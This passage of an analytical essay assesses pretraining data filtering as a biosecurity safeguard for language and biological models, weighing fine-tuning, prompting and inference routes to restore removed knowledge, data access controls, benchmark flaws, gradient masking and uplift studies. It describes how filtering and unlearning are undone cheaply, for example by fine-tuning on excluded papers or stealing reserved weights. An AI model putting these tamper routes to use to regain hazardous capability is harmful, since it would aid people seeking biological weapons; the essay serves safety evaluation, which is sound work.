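The cost of finding the data varies widely. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest filtered model's performance for less than $80 of computing time, using freely downloadable sequences. That figure leaves out the cost of finding and preparing the data. They consider the omission reasonable for proteins, where most data is public, but perhaps not for other kinds of model. O'Brien and colleagues think that finding good data could become the main obstacle for someone attacking a language model. They point out that the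 WMDP datasets and test questions, which cover only proxy knowledge, cost over $200,000 to make, and they expect truly hazardous material to be harder to assemble.

That figure probably overstates the obstacle. It includes the cost of writing test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. The biology texts are papers from PubMed, a public index of medical research. The figure is also what the first collector paid, and researchers can now apply for the finished collection. If someone assembled a more dangerous one and leaked it, later attackers would pay nothing, as with the attack programs that worried Swire.

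O'Brien and colleagues offer a partial reply in discussing search tools. If an attacker can find the missing information by searching, so can a person without a model, and the model adds little by repeating it. This reply is fairly convincing for facts that a person can read and understand, but much weaker for biological models. Someone can download every known viral sequence and still not know which mutation would help a virus evade the immune system. The danger comes from what a model can compute from the sequences, so a filtered model and a public dataset may together provide an ability that neither provides alone.

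Calling filtering obscurity in Kerckhoffs's sense would be a stretch, because the filtered papers aren't secret and the developer doesn't pretend otherwise. A closer comparison is the Bramah lock before Hobbs made the method of picking it famous. Filtering adds work for the attacker, but that work can decrease through no fault of the developer.

### Keeping biological data out of reach

If the protection depends on the data being hard to get, one response is to restrict access to it. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to control access to the models or to the data needed to train them for dangerous tasks. Several groups proposed such controls in 2026.

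The most detailed proposal, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 includes the genetic sequences of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. Researchers would get this data through managed access, with logs of who took what. Level 4 covers data on variants with enhanced transmissibility, virulence or ability to evade immunity, from viral families that could cause a human pandemic. The authorities would screen researchers before giving them access to Level 4 data, and the researchers would have to work inside a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where they run their own code and can take out only checked results. If they trained a model there on highly hazardous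 data, they couldn't take the weights away.

The idea has some support. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), more than 100 researchers have endorsed governing certain biological data the way sensitive health records are already handled. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a paper in *Science*, also calls for restrictions on a narrow set of pathogen data, refined through regular reviews. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would instead control who can use the models, which is hard to do if anyone can download the weights.

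Bloomfield and colleagues argue that there is less reason to worry about releasing a model openly if researchers adequately control the data an attacker would need for fine-tuning. The model's safety would then depend partly on keeping that data secret. This still isn't the kind of obscurity that engineers object to, because under their proposal the rules would be public and access would depend on things like verified identity and hardware keys. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the data resembles the message that a cipher protects, and everyone agrees that messages may be secret.

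But the safety of a published model would now depend on a secret that nobody can change. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest hiding watermarks in datasets, which could help officials trace a leak to its source but wouldn't get the data back. The research environments are a better answer because researchers use the data without holding a copy, which avoids the problem the French army had when every officer carried a codebook.

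The proposal covers only newly created data, so it would not have made Maiwald's attack any harder, since that attack used a public protein database from 2021. Its value depends on whether the most dangerous abilities require data that mostly doesn't exist yet, especially measurements of what particular mutations do. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the proposal's levels if large models generalize well from sequence data.

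The blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the concern that this proposal's restrictions could also hinder the response to an epidemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, since sharing data quickly can save many lives. But by the time the outbreak ends, copies of that data will be all over the world, and reimposing the restrictions won't remove them.

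## How a filtered model can regain what was left out

Someone with enough time and money can teach a filtered model nearly anything that its training data lacked. It is therefore more useful to ask how much data, computing power and skill this would take than to call filtering "brittle", which suggests that it either works fully or fails completely.

Someone can train the model further on the missing text, supply the text through the prompt or a search engine, or rely on the model to work out the missing facts from material the filter let through. These routes differ greatly in difficulty, and making one harder does little good if another stays easy.

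### Further training on the missing text

The main evidence on further training comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained a set of models from scratch. Each has 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion with extra science and instructional material. One model got unfiltered data, and the others got data from the strong or the weak filter. The models were otherwise the same, so the team could attribute differences in what they knew to the filters. None of them is a strong model. The team stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50 percent on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing scores 25 percent, and used the rest of its computing budget for filtering experiments.

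For comparison, the team also took the unfiltered model and tried to suppress the same knowledge after pretraining. One version used circuit breaking, and another added latent adversarial training, in which the trainer disturbs the model's activations to bring out the unwanted answers and trains the model not to give them despite the disturbance. Before any attacks, filtering and circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge about equally well. Circuit breaking lowered scores more on multiple-choice questions, while filtering lowered them more when the model had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. Neither much harmed general knowledge.

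Then the team fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers, the same ones that had supplied the filter's keywords. Each step of fine-tuning adjusted the weights once, using a batch of 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens. The longest runs went through the papers twice, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the versions with circuit breaking. They also did best in all but one of the team's other tests of tampering with weights or activations. The exception was an attack on the activations that raised multiple-choice scores, perhaps only by teaching the model tricks for such tests. Circuit breaking held up better than filtering when the attacker only put 16 sample questions and their answers in the prompt.

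The experiment stopped at 10,000 steps, and there is no evidence that the models would have resisted for much longer. O'Brien and colleagues present this figure as the length of attack that their models resisted, whereas Maiwald and colleagues cite it as the most training needed to recover what the model lost.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate the cost of the attack. O'Brien's team made four runs, which together took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, so a single run that adjusts all the weights takes close to 10 chip-hours, or about $50 at $5 per chip-hour. The attack uses about 0.055 percent as many tokens as the pretraining it partly reverses.

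O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that extra steps are a weak obstacle. Someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the hardware, code and expertise to run several thousand more at little extra cost. Most of the work is learning how to fine-tune a model and collecting good text, both of which come before the first step. The researchers didn't have to collect text for their attack, because they already had the papers they had designed the filter to exclude. A real attacker with a messier collection might need more training to get the same result, or might never get it.

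However, a real attacker might have a better method, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks could probably extract more than theirs did. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that missing information explains the resistance. In their fine-tuning runs, the filtered model's advantage could disappear or even reverse without any change in the information either model started with.

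Biological sequence models such as Evo 2, whose developers left certain viruses out of the training data, can also regain at least some of the missing ability through further training on viral sequences.

Only the first attacker has to teach the model what was filtered out. That person can then post the new weights for everyone else to download for free. Filtering still stops someone who downloads the original model, asks it a question and gives up when the answer is bad. It stops fewer people once a restored copy is in circulation, and for a popular model, one hobbyist may be enough to make that copy.

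O'Brien's team tried to make relearning harder by giving models false beliefs, hoping these would be harder to correct than ignorance. They had another language model rewrite the hazardous papers so that the biology was wrong, and mixed the altered papers into the final phase of training. The models then seemed to learn slightly more slowly under attack, but training on the false papers often raised filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The team suspects that text resembling real biology made the models better at guessing.

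The suppression that Glarou and Jaggi added to filtering worked better. At the largest model size, it increased the amount of medical text an attacker needed twentyfold, but the total was still only 2.09 million tokens, or about 0.01 percent as many as the model had seen in pretraining. The suppression also made the model somewhat worse at biology, the nearest subject it was supposed to keep.

### How the cost changes with model size

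All of these models are far smaller than the ones people worry about most, so it matters a lot what happens as models grow. The best evidence comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, in which Neil Rathi and Alec Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as the subject to remove.

If a travel guide contains one paragraph about malaria, a filter that works on whole documents must either discard the guide or let the paragraph through. Rathi and Radford's classifier instead labels each token in context, so "virus" can count as medical on one page and not on another. They tried two ways of handling the flagged tokens. With loss masking, the model still processes a medical phrase but isn't trained to predict it. With removal, a placeholder replaces the phrase, so the model never processes it. Loss masking keeps the sentences intact,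 which should help the model learn the permitted words around the medical ones, but it may also let the model learn something about the medical ones. Filtering by token could make models as bad at medicine as filtering by document did, with less damage to their ability in biology.

Rathi and Radford describe the effect as a compute slowdown. Suppose that a filtered model, pretrained with an amount of computing power C, predicts medical text with a certain average error. They estimate the smaller amount C′ that an unfiltered model would need to reach the same error. The slowdown is then

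C / C′

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. The model trained with token removal therefore did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model given one seven-thousandth of the training. One of the filtered models produced the statement "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering, because the unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than the filtered ones did.

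A 7,000-fold slowdown describes how little the model knows before an attack. An attacker does not have to work 7,000 times as hard, because a very ignorant model can still learn quickly. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model, the model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the one with RMU, the unlearning method. Loss masking needed 3 times as many, and document filtering only 1.5 times. With every safeguard, larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining, though RMU weakened faster with size than filtering did.

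The table gives Glarou and Jaggi's figures for how much medical text, in millions of tokens, each filtered model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
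| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Document filtering got no harder to undo as the models grew. An attacker needed about 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel, to undo it in the largest model. That was slightly less than for the smallest model, even though the largest had trained on about nine times as much text. Token filtering and suppression did get harder to undo. The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because Glarou and Jaggi filtered out a larger share of tokens at that size and used a weaker setting for suppression.

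The 100,000 tokens here are far fewer than the 305 million in O'Brien's attack, probably in part because the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next token of a medical paper, which may depend largely on style and vocabulary that a model can pick up from a few dozen papers. O'Brien's team asked about particular facts, and a model usually has to come across a fact to learn it. One of Glarou and Jaggi's results fits this explanation. They continued the attack on their largest suppressed model well past the point where it matched the unfiltered model on medical papers, but it was still worse at medical questions than the model with filtering alone. An attacker who wants help with a weapon needs the facts, so O'Brien's figure is probably the better guide to how much training such an attacker would need, although it is also low.

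Nobody knows whether these trends continue up to the largest models. Rathi and Radford suggest that the benefit of filtering could rise with model size and then fall. A capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents the filter misses, or from a few examples retrieved by a search tool. The published evidence on language models more or less ends at 7 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford call for experiments on larger models.

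### Putting the text in the prompt

An attacker who has a paper that was left out of the training data can paste it into the prompt. This takes very little effort, requires no special skill, and doesn't involve changing the model's weights.

O'Brien's team tested this with an open-book exam. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 papers in their hazardous collection. They instructed it to write questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The closed-book version gave the models only the question, and the open-book version added the abstract. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well on the open-book version.

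A filtered model should still be able to answer from a text it is given, because it has learned to find stated facts in a paragraph by training on hundreds of billions of tokens about other subjects. That skill works on a virology abstract as well as on a tax guide. To prevent this, a developer would have to damage the model's ability to read about one subject. Circuit breaking did roughly that, and those models resisted answering even with the abstract in the prompt, until the team fine-tuned them as well.

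The open-book exam is an easy test, however, because it was designed so that a non-expert could find each answer in the abstract without help. A model would be much more dangerous if it could turn material its user can't follow into something that works.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested something closer to this, in computer science instead of biology. They used three open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and 20 famous algorithms, including Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. For each algorithm, they used unlearning to suppress a model's recall of it. They then gave the model a programming problem with a time limit too short for a slower method, and let it write code, run it and try again.

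With no hints, the three models averaged success rates of about 7, 30 and 35 percent. When the prompt included a step-by-step explanation in ordinary language, the averages rose to about 47, 73 and 73 percent, and two of the models succeeded at least once with every algorithm on the list. One of them, Gemma-4-12B, never came up with Strassen's method for multiplying grids of numbers unaided, but got it right in 88 percent of attempts once the prompt described the steps. So a model can build a working program from a description in its prompt.

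Some knowledge of the algorithms probably survived the unlearning, and the hints may have helped the model recall it. A model that had never encountered Strassen's method might have done worse with the same explanation. But turning a clear description into working code depends mostly on general programming skill, which a filter aimed at particular algorithms would not remove.

### Inferring what no document states

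Further training and prompting both require someone to have the missing text, but a model that can infer what is missing doesn't need that text. The inference might even happen during pretraining, so the attacker wouldn't have to do any work to produce it.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Treutlein and colleagues, is the classic study of whether a model can work out a fact that was removed from its training data when hints of it remain scattered across other documents. It dates from when GPT-4 was among the best models available.

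In one experiment, researchers chose a hidden value, z, and generated training documents that each depended on z without stating it. After fine-tuning a model on these documents, they asked it questions that it could answer reliably only if it had learned z. In one task, z was the identity of a city, such as Paris, which the documents called "City 50337". Each document gave the city's distance or direction from a known city at least 2,000 kilometers away. One distance places the unknown city somewhere on a circle, a second leaves about two candidates, and a third usually identifies it, so finding the city requires combining information from several documents.

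The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 such documents for each of five hidden cities, with no examples of the questions they would ask later. When asked which city each number stood for, the model answered correctly 56 percent of the time on average. It could also often pick out the local food from a list that included dishes from neighboring countries. The model had probably worked out the cities during training, because it wrote out no reasoning before answering and did much worse when the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead.

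In the same comparison, the researchers put up to 200 documents in the prompt, and GPT-3.5 learned essentially nothing from them in the city task. A prompt may therefore be a poor substitute for training when the knowledge is a pattern across thousands of examples that nobody has written down as a fact. Better models are probably less limited in this way, because GPT-4 learned more from the prompt than GPT-3.5 did in the team's preliminary tests.

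Other tasks were harder. Some models trained on coin flips and had to tell a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time from one that lands heads 80 percent of the time. Doing this with reasonable confidence takes more than 120 flips. The models' answers were often wrong, but those trained on the 80 percent coin consistently gave more weight to 80 percent. In another task, the examples came from a mixture of two unnamed mathematical functions, and the models did only somewhat better than chance at identifying them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in every task given to both. Treutlein and colleagues still thought the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in cases that mattered for safety, where the hidden structure would be much more complex and no one would have written a tidy dataset around it.

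*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), a follow-up, found a similar difference between a larger and a smaller model. GPT-4o learned facts about invented chatbots and used them to work out which chatbot had produced certain examples in its training data, while GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability. The study also notes that this kind of inference is hard to monitor. A fairly simple classifier can detect a hazardous paper in a prompt, but when a model makes the connection inside its weights, there is no text to check.

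Filtering has trouble preventing this because filters check documents one at a time. Every document in the Paris experiment would have passed a filter for statements about Paris. A filter for hazardous biology has the same weakness if a dangerous conclusion follows from several papers that are each harmless. O'Brien's strong filter offers some protection because it removed whole areas of biology, including many of the hints as well as the particular facts, but it also removed useful science.

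A model can also work out missing information after training, when a user gives it a problem. Zhao and colleagues found that their three models between them reinvented 11 of the 20 suppressed algorithms without hints. The models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms rated lower on a programming site's difficulty scale, but none of the 6 rated highest. Zhao and colleagues conclude that current language models have limited ability to make fundamental discoveries of this kind. That conclusion seems fair for models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, but not for the best models of 2026.

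### What stronger models change

By July 2026, a model had found a cryptographic attack that was in nobody's training data. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found this attack on HAWK, a method for digital signatures. Websites use such signatures to prove their identity. HAWK's designers had built it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review in a competition to choose new US standards.

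HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice if they could find it efficiently, but had left open whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found. Mythos Preview found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, this reduced the expected amount of computation needed to recover the secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but their keys would need to be twice as long to provide the security their designers intended.

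The whole process took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked in parallel and exchanged messages. One rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to make it work. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas.

No filter could have removed this attack from the training data, because no document contained it. The forum post in favor of filtering, written before this result, predicted that the dangers filtering is meant to delay would appear before models learned to reinvent missing knowledge. In mathematics, models clearly have that ability already.

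But Mythos Preview began with an extensive review of the published literature, which included the proof that a symmetry would be useful, and it could consult that literature throughout. A model that had never seen lattice cryptography and could not look it up would first have had to rebuild much of the field. Zhao's experiment is closer to that situation, but it used far weaker models. In published work, nobody has filtered a whole subject out of the training data of a model as strong as Mythos Preview and measured how much of the subject it could reconstruct.

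An attacker who has the relevant papers can fine-tune a model on them for under $100 or paste them into a prompt for free. Spending $100,000 on inference to get the same knowledge makes sense only when the text is unavailable, either because someone restricts access to it, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose for pathogen data, or because nobody has written it yet. If the price of inference falls, restricting data will protect less than it does now, at least in fields where reasoning can take the place of data.

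Whether biology is one of those fields depends on how much the permitted material already implies. Let X be everything that a model has read or can look up, and let Y be the missing fact. Whatever the model works out is some function f of X, and by a standard theorem of information theory,

I(f(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the same measure that Deeb and Roger used to define unlearning. In words, reasoning can bring out what the permitted material implies about the missing fact, but it can't add anything. A stronger model gets closer to the limit and never passes it.

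If the permitted text has no bearing on a question, a model can only guess at the answer, however capable it is. This limit was no obstacle with HAWK, because the published specification completely determines the lattice and therefore whether the symmetry exists. Finding the symmetry only required enough skill. A virus has no such specification. Whether a particular mutation helps it spread depends on cells, immune systems and a long evolutionary history, and people mostly find out by experiment.

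In practice, permitted text often contains some information about the missing facts, including text on general biochemistry, harmless relatives of dangerous viruses and measurements on other proteins. The protein experiments in the previous section suggest that the amount of information varies a lot from task to task. Nobody has a good estimate of the amount for the tasks that matter most.

The other big difference is how easily the model can check its ideas. Mythos Preview could turn its attack on HAWK into a program and see whether it worked, so a wrong idea wasted little time. This is not always possible, even in cryptography. The same model also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, but nobody could ever carry out that attack because it requires about 2¹⁰⁵ encrypted messages. The model took about a week to come up with the idea, and two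 researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was right.

A laboratory test may require cells, equipment, trained staff and weeks of waiting. One of Zhao's models needed 11 rounds of trial and correction to arrive at something like Dijkstra's algorithm. That many rounds take little time on a computer but could take most of a year in a laboratory. A model can suggest better experiments, which reduces failures, but someone still has to run them.

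If this is right, filtering should lose its value soonest in subjects where a model can check its own ideas on a computer. Software security is the obvious example, because a model can run code to see whether it breaks. Moonshot's filtered model kept most of its score on the company's hacking test, which is consistent with this, but the score doesn't show whether the model inferred the missing material or the filter had left much of it in. Chemistry probably falls in between, because a model can calculate some reactions from general principles, while others have to be tested in a lab.

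The need for laboratory data protects least against people who have a laboratory. Each experiment adds to X, and a user can report the results in the prompt and ask what to try next. Developers could not have filtered out those results, because they did not exist when the model was trained.

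## How tests can overstate what filtering achieved

Developers can't look through a model's weights to see which parts of virology are missing, so they have to ask it questions and infer the gaps from its mistakes. If a filtered model does badly on such a test, its developer might announce that it can't help anyone make a biological weapon. The developer is then assuming that the model failed because it lacks the knowledge in the questions, that it therefore also lacks the more dangerous knowledge nobody would put in a public test, and that a model without either is no use to a person with a search engine and a laboratory. Any of these assumptions can be wrong even if the score is accurate.

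### What a multiple-choice score measures

Both published filtering experiments used WMDP, a test with about 4,000 questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. According to *The WMDP Benchmark*, a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of making a weapon.

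The "likely" depends on whether the public questions are a good stand-in for more dangerous ones, and the WMDP paper includes a small check of this. Two open-weight models were tested, before and after unlearning, on 122 biology questions that had been removed from the test as too sensitive to publish. Each time, the models did about as well on these private questions as on the public ones. This is decent evidence that the public questions track more hazardous knowledge. But the private questions came from the same project and have the same format, so they can't show whether a model that fails them would be useless to someone trying to make a weapon.

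The answers to some questions can also be guessed from the choices alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology questions, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They also showed three other language models the answer choices without the questions. The models scored between 50 and 55 percent, and all three answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly. The table gives the accuracy of O'Brien's own models, in percent, with those 405 questions separated out.

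| Training data | All questions | The 405 with shortcuts | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |

Shortcuts can make a filtered model look more knowledgeable than it is, because it can answer many of the 405 shortcut questions correctly without knowing the biology. But they also inflate the drop in score that filtering seems to cause. These questions make up less than a third of the test, yet about half of the drop in the overall score came from them. Although some of that drop is probably lost knowledge, a model that has read less biology may also be worse at noticing which answer sounds right, and losing that ability doesn't improve safety. On the other 868 questions, the strong filter lowered the score by 8.5 points, compared with 12.9 on the full test.

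O'Brien's team also checked whether the filtered models were just less used to this kind of test. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 extra multiple-choice documents, screened to remove hazardous biology. Both models gained about two points, so the gap between them remained, which suggests the filtered model didn't know the answers.

The format of the test made a bigger difference. The filtered models scored about 34 percent on the 868 questions when they could compare the choices, but they scored at about chance when they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. A developer could truthfully report either result. The chance-level score sounds much more reassuring, but it is weaker evidence of ignorance because it comes from a harder test.

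The filters also had an advantage on WMDP because their keywords came from papers in a collection that the WMDP team had used to write the biology questions. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can remove much of a subject when its designers have the test's source material. It is much weaker evidence that a filter can remove a hazardous topic that is missing from both the papers and the questions.

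### Anthropic's one-third reduction

The Anthropic experiment had a similar overlap. Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier on artificial documents, and made the harmful documents by having a model answer WMDP questions. They then trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents, one model on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data, and used WMDP again to measure the difference.

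Chen and colleagues' headline result is a 33 percent reduction in how far the model scored above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The unfiltered model scored 33.7 percent and the filtered model scored 30.8 percent. Because both scores are close to 25, a difference of only 2.9 points becomes a large percentage. Chen and colleagues give each score a margin of 0.4 points. If both scores were off by that much in opposite directions, the true reduction could be as low as 25 percent or as high as 41 percent.

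It is easier to see what this means by supposing that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. If it knows a share k of the answers, its expected accuracy is

k + (1 − k) / 4

By this estimate, the unfiltered model had learned roughly 12 of every 100 answers and the filtered model roughly 8. This is the same result as a one-third reduction, but the counts make it clearer that the filtered model had still learned most of what the unfiltered one had.

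A partial reduction like this supports the claim that filtering can work. The filtered model lost some of the relevant knowledge, with no significant loss on the tests of harmless abilities, so the classifier must have picked out roughly the right documents. But nobody knows whether an attacker would need the missing answers, so the result doesn't show that a third of attackers would fail, or that any would. The team also chose the threshold after seeing results at several, which tends to make the result look better than it is. They left it to future work to measure how much of the reduction would remain after fine-tuning, or when a prompt contained the missing information.

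The result also can't be carried over to a larger model. The Anthropic team describes its model only as medium-sized, and that model knew little of the material even without filtering. A model that would know 80 of the 100 answers without filtering would still know over 50 if filtering removed a third of those 80.

### Hazardous text that the filter misses

Another way to judge a filter is to estimate how much hazardous text it lets through. If a dataset has N tokens, a share h of them is hazardous, and the filter catches a share r of those, the amount left is

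N × h × (1 − r)

A filter can catch a high percentage of the hazardous text in a large dataset and still leave a lot of it behind. Suppose, using made-up figures, that 0.1 percent of a 500-billion-token dataset is hazardous and the filter catches 95 percent of that. Of the 500 million hazardous tokens, 25 million would remain, which is about 4,000 papers at the average length of those O'Brien's team used for fine-tuning. Catching 99 percent would still leave 5 million tokens, or about 800 papers.

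It is hard to say how much a model would learn from that library. The leftover text would be about one token in every 20,000, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers don't yet fully understand how training data relates to the abilities that emerge. The effect also depends on which documents the filter misses. If the misses were random, about a twentieth of the text on every hazardous topic would remain in the training data. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of document, such as long, mostly harmless reports that contain a dangerous passage, or text in a language that was rare in the classifier's own training data. Some topics could then remain almost intact even if the filter removed 95 percent of hazardous text overall.

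It is also unclear whether the hazardous documents that filters miss become a bigger problem as models grow. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data. The number of documents the attacker needs stays roughly the same for larger models. If ordinary hazardous documents work the same way, developers will need more accurate filters as their datasets grow, because a filter that catches the same share of these documents will miss more of them. But they may not work the same way, since poisoned documents are designed to affect the model and ordinary virology papers aren't. Filtering in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* also became more effective with scale, although the filters presumably missed some hazardous material too.

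A filter that misses very little hazardous text also removes harmless text. Shilov and colleagues point out that only 44 percent of the documents the filter in *Deep Ignorance* flagged were hazardous.

### Training around labeling errors

Shilov and colleagues tried selective gradient masking, a method that doesn't require a filter to find all the hazardous text. It leaves that text in the training data but tries to confine what the model learns from it to a small set of weights, which the developer then deletes.

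In each layer of the model, the team reserved a small part of the machinery for the unwanted subject. Training then treats text in three ways, depending on its label:

- For text labeled as hazardous, the training program works out the usual adjustments to all the weights but applies only those for the reserved weights.
- For some of the text labeled as harmless, it switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to manage without them.
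- The remaining text, including any hazardous passages that the labeler missed, trains the whole model in the ordinary way.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

A missed passage does less damage than it would with filtering. The reserved weights already handle the subject, so the passage mostly changes them, and deleting them removes most of what the model learned from it. The team measured this with a tiny model trained on simple stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is less than 1 percent of the unlabeled amount. With filtering, every missed token has its full effect. At the rate measured here, the 25 million missed tokens in the example above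 would have the effect of about 170,000. That estimate is probably too optimistic, since Spanish is much easier to tell from English than hazardous virology is from ordinary virology.

In their other, more realistic experiment, the team tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, and compared masking with two filters. One filter dropped only biology articles, and a stricter one also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of general ability, the masked model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model. It also kept more knowledge of the neighboring sciences than the strictly filtered model. However, training with masking took about 5 or 6 percent more computing power to reach the same general ability.

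Masking and strict filtering each took about 92 million tokens of biology text to undo, compared with 85 million for the weaker filter and 13 million for RMU, the unlearning method. So masking's main benefit seems to be that it still works when some data is mislabeled and preserves more of the model's knowledge of related subjects.

These models were too small to get meaningful scores on WMDP, so the team measured how well they predicted text instead. That measure may reflect vocabulary more than useful facts.

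Unlike filtering, masking also produces a complete version of the model, which exists until the developer deletes the reserved weights. Shilov and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a company could give the complete version to trusted users such as biosecurity researchers. But the company must then keep the reserved weights secret, because an attacker who stole them could immediately restore the knowledge.

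### From answering questions to helping a person

Even a perfect test of what a model knows wouldn't show whether that knowledge helps anyone do anything. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of the time without their misuse classifiers.

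Of the people with access to the models, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. The models did very well on written biology tests, but in the laboratory they often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any model.

The trial could easily have missed a real benefit from the models, because only nine people finished the core tasks, far fewer than the researchers had planned for. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that a person with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as a person without one, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models have also improved a great deal since the trial.

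The same generation of models made a much bigger difference in tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so a more skilled user could probably have got more out of them.

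A lower test score may therefore exaggerate what filtering achieved in the laboratory, where the models of 2025 gave novices little help that a filter could have taken away. It may be a better guide to planning and design work on a computer. To find out, researchers would need three groups of people attempting the same task. Let A be the success rate with the internet alone, F the rate with a filtered model as well, and U the rate with an unfiltered model instead. Then

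U − F = the help that filtering removed

F − A = the help that remains

A developer who wants to show that filtering works will naturally report the first difference, but the second is what matters for safety. Testing the model alone measures neither difference. Neither of these trials compared a filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one, so they can't provide the figures.

The people using the filtered model would also need the tools real users have, such as web search, a collection of papers and a way to run code, because a test of the model's memory alone can't detect what it does with text it is given.

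### What an inability argument would need

*Safety Cases* sets out what a developer would have to establish to argue that a model is safe because it can't do serious harm. The argument has to hold in any realistic setting, even if the developer publishes the weights. It rests on five claims:

1. The developer's testers have chosen harmless proxy tasks, and a model that fails them couldn't carry out the dangerous plans they stand for.
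2. The model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
3. Fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
4. The model will go on failing for as long as it is in use, even as it learns or people modify it.
5. The testers are about as good as real attackers at thinking of dangerous plans.

WMDP offers some support for the claim about proxy tasks, but a developer still has to decide what score is low enough. The guide gives one example of a proxy task as scoring above 50 percent on questions about developing bioweapons. By that standard, O'Brien's filtered models would count as unable to help, and the unfiltered one would count as dangerous by less than three points. The 50 percent figure is only an example, and a real safety case would have to justify its threshold.

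The guide recommends fine-tuning a model to uncover abilities it has but doesn't show. Fine-tuning a filtered model on hazardous text may instead teach it something new. The difference matters to a researcher testing whether the filter worked, but not to the safety of a published model, because an attacker can fine-tune it too. If someone with the right papers can restore the knowledge for less than $100, the model won't keep failing at hazardous tasks for as long as it is in use. The developer would have to show that attackers can't get the papers, or that the model would be harmless even with the knowledge restored.

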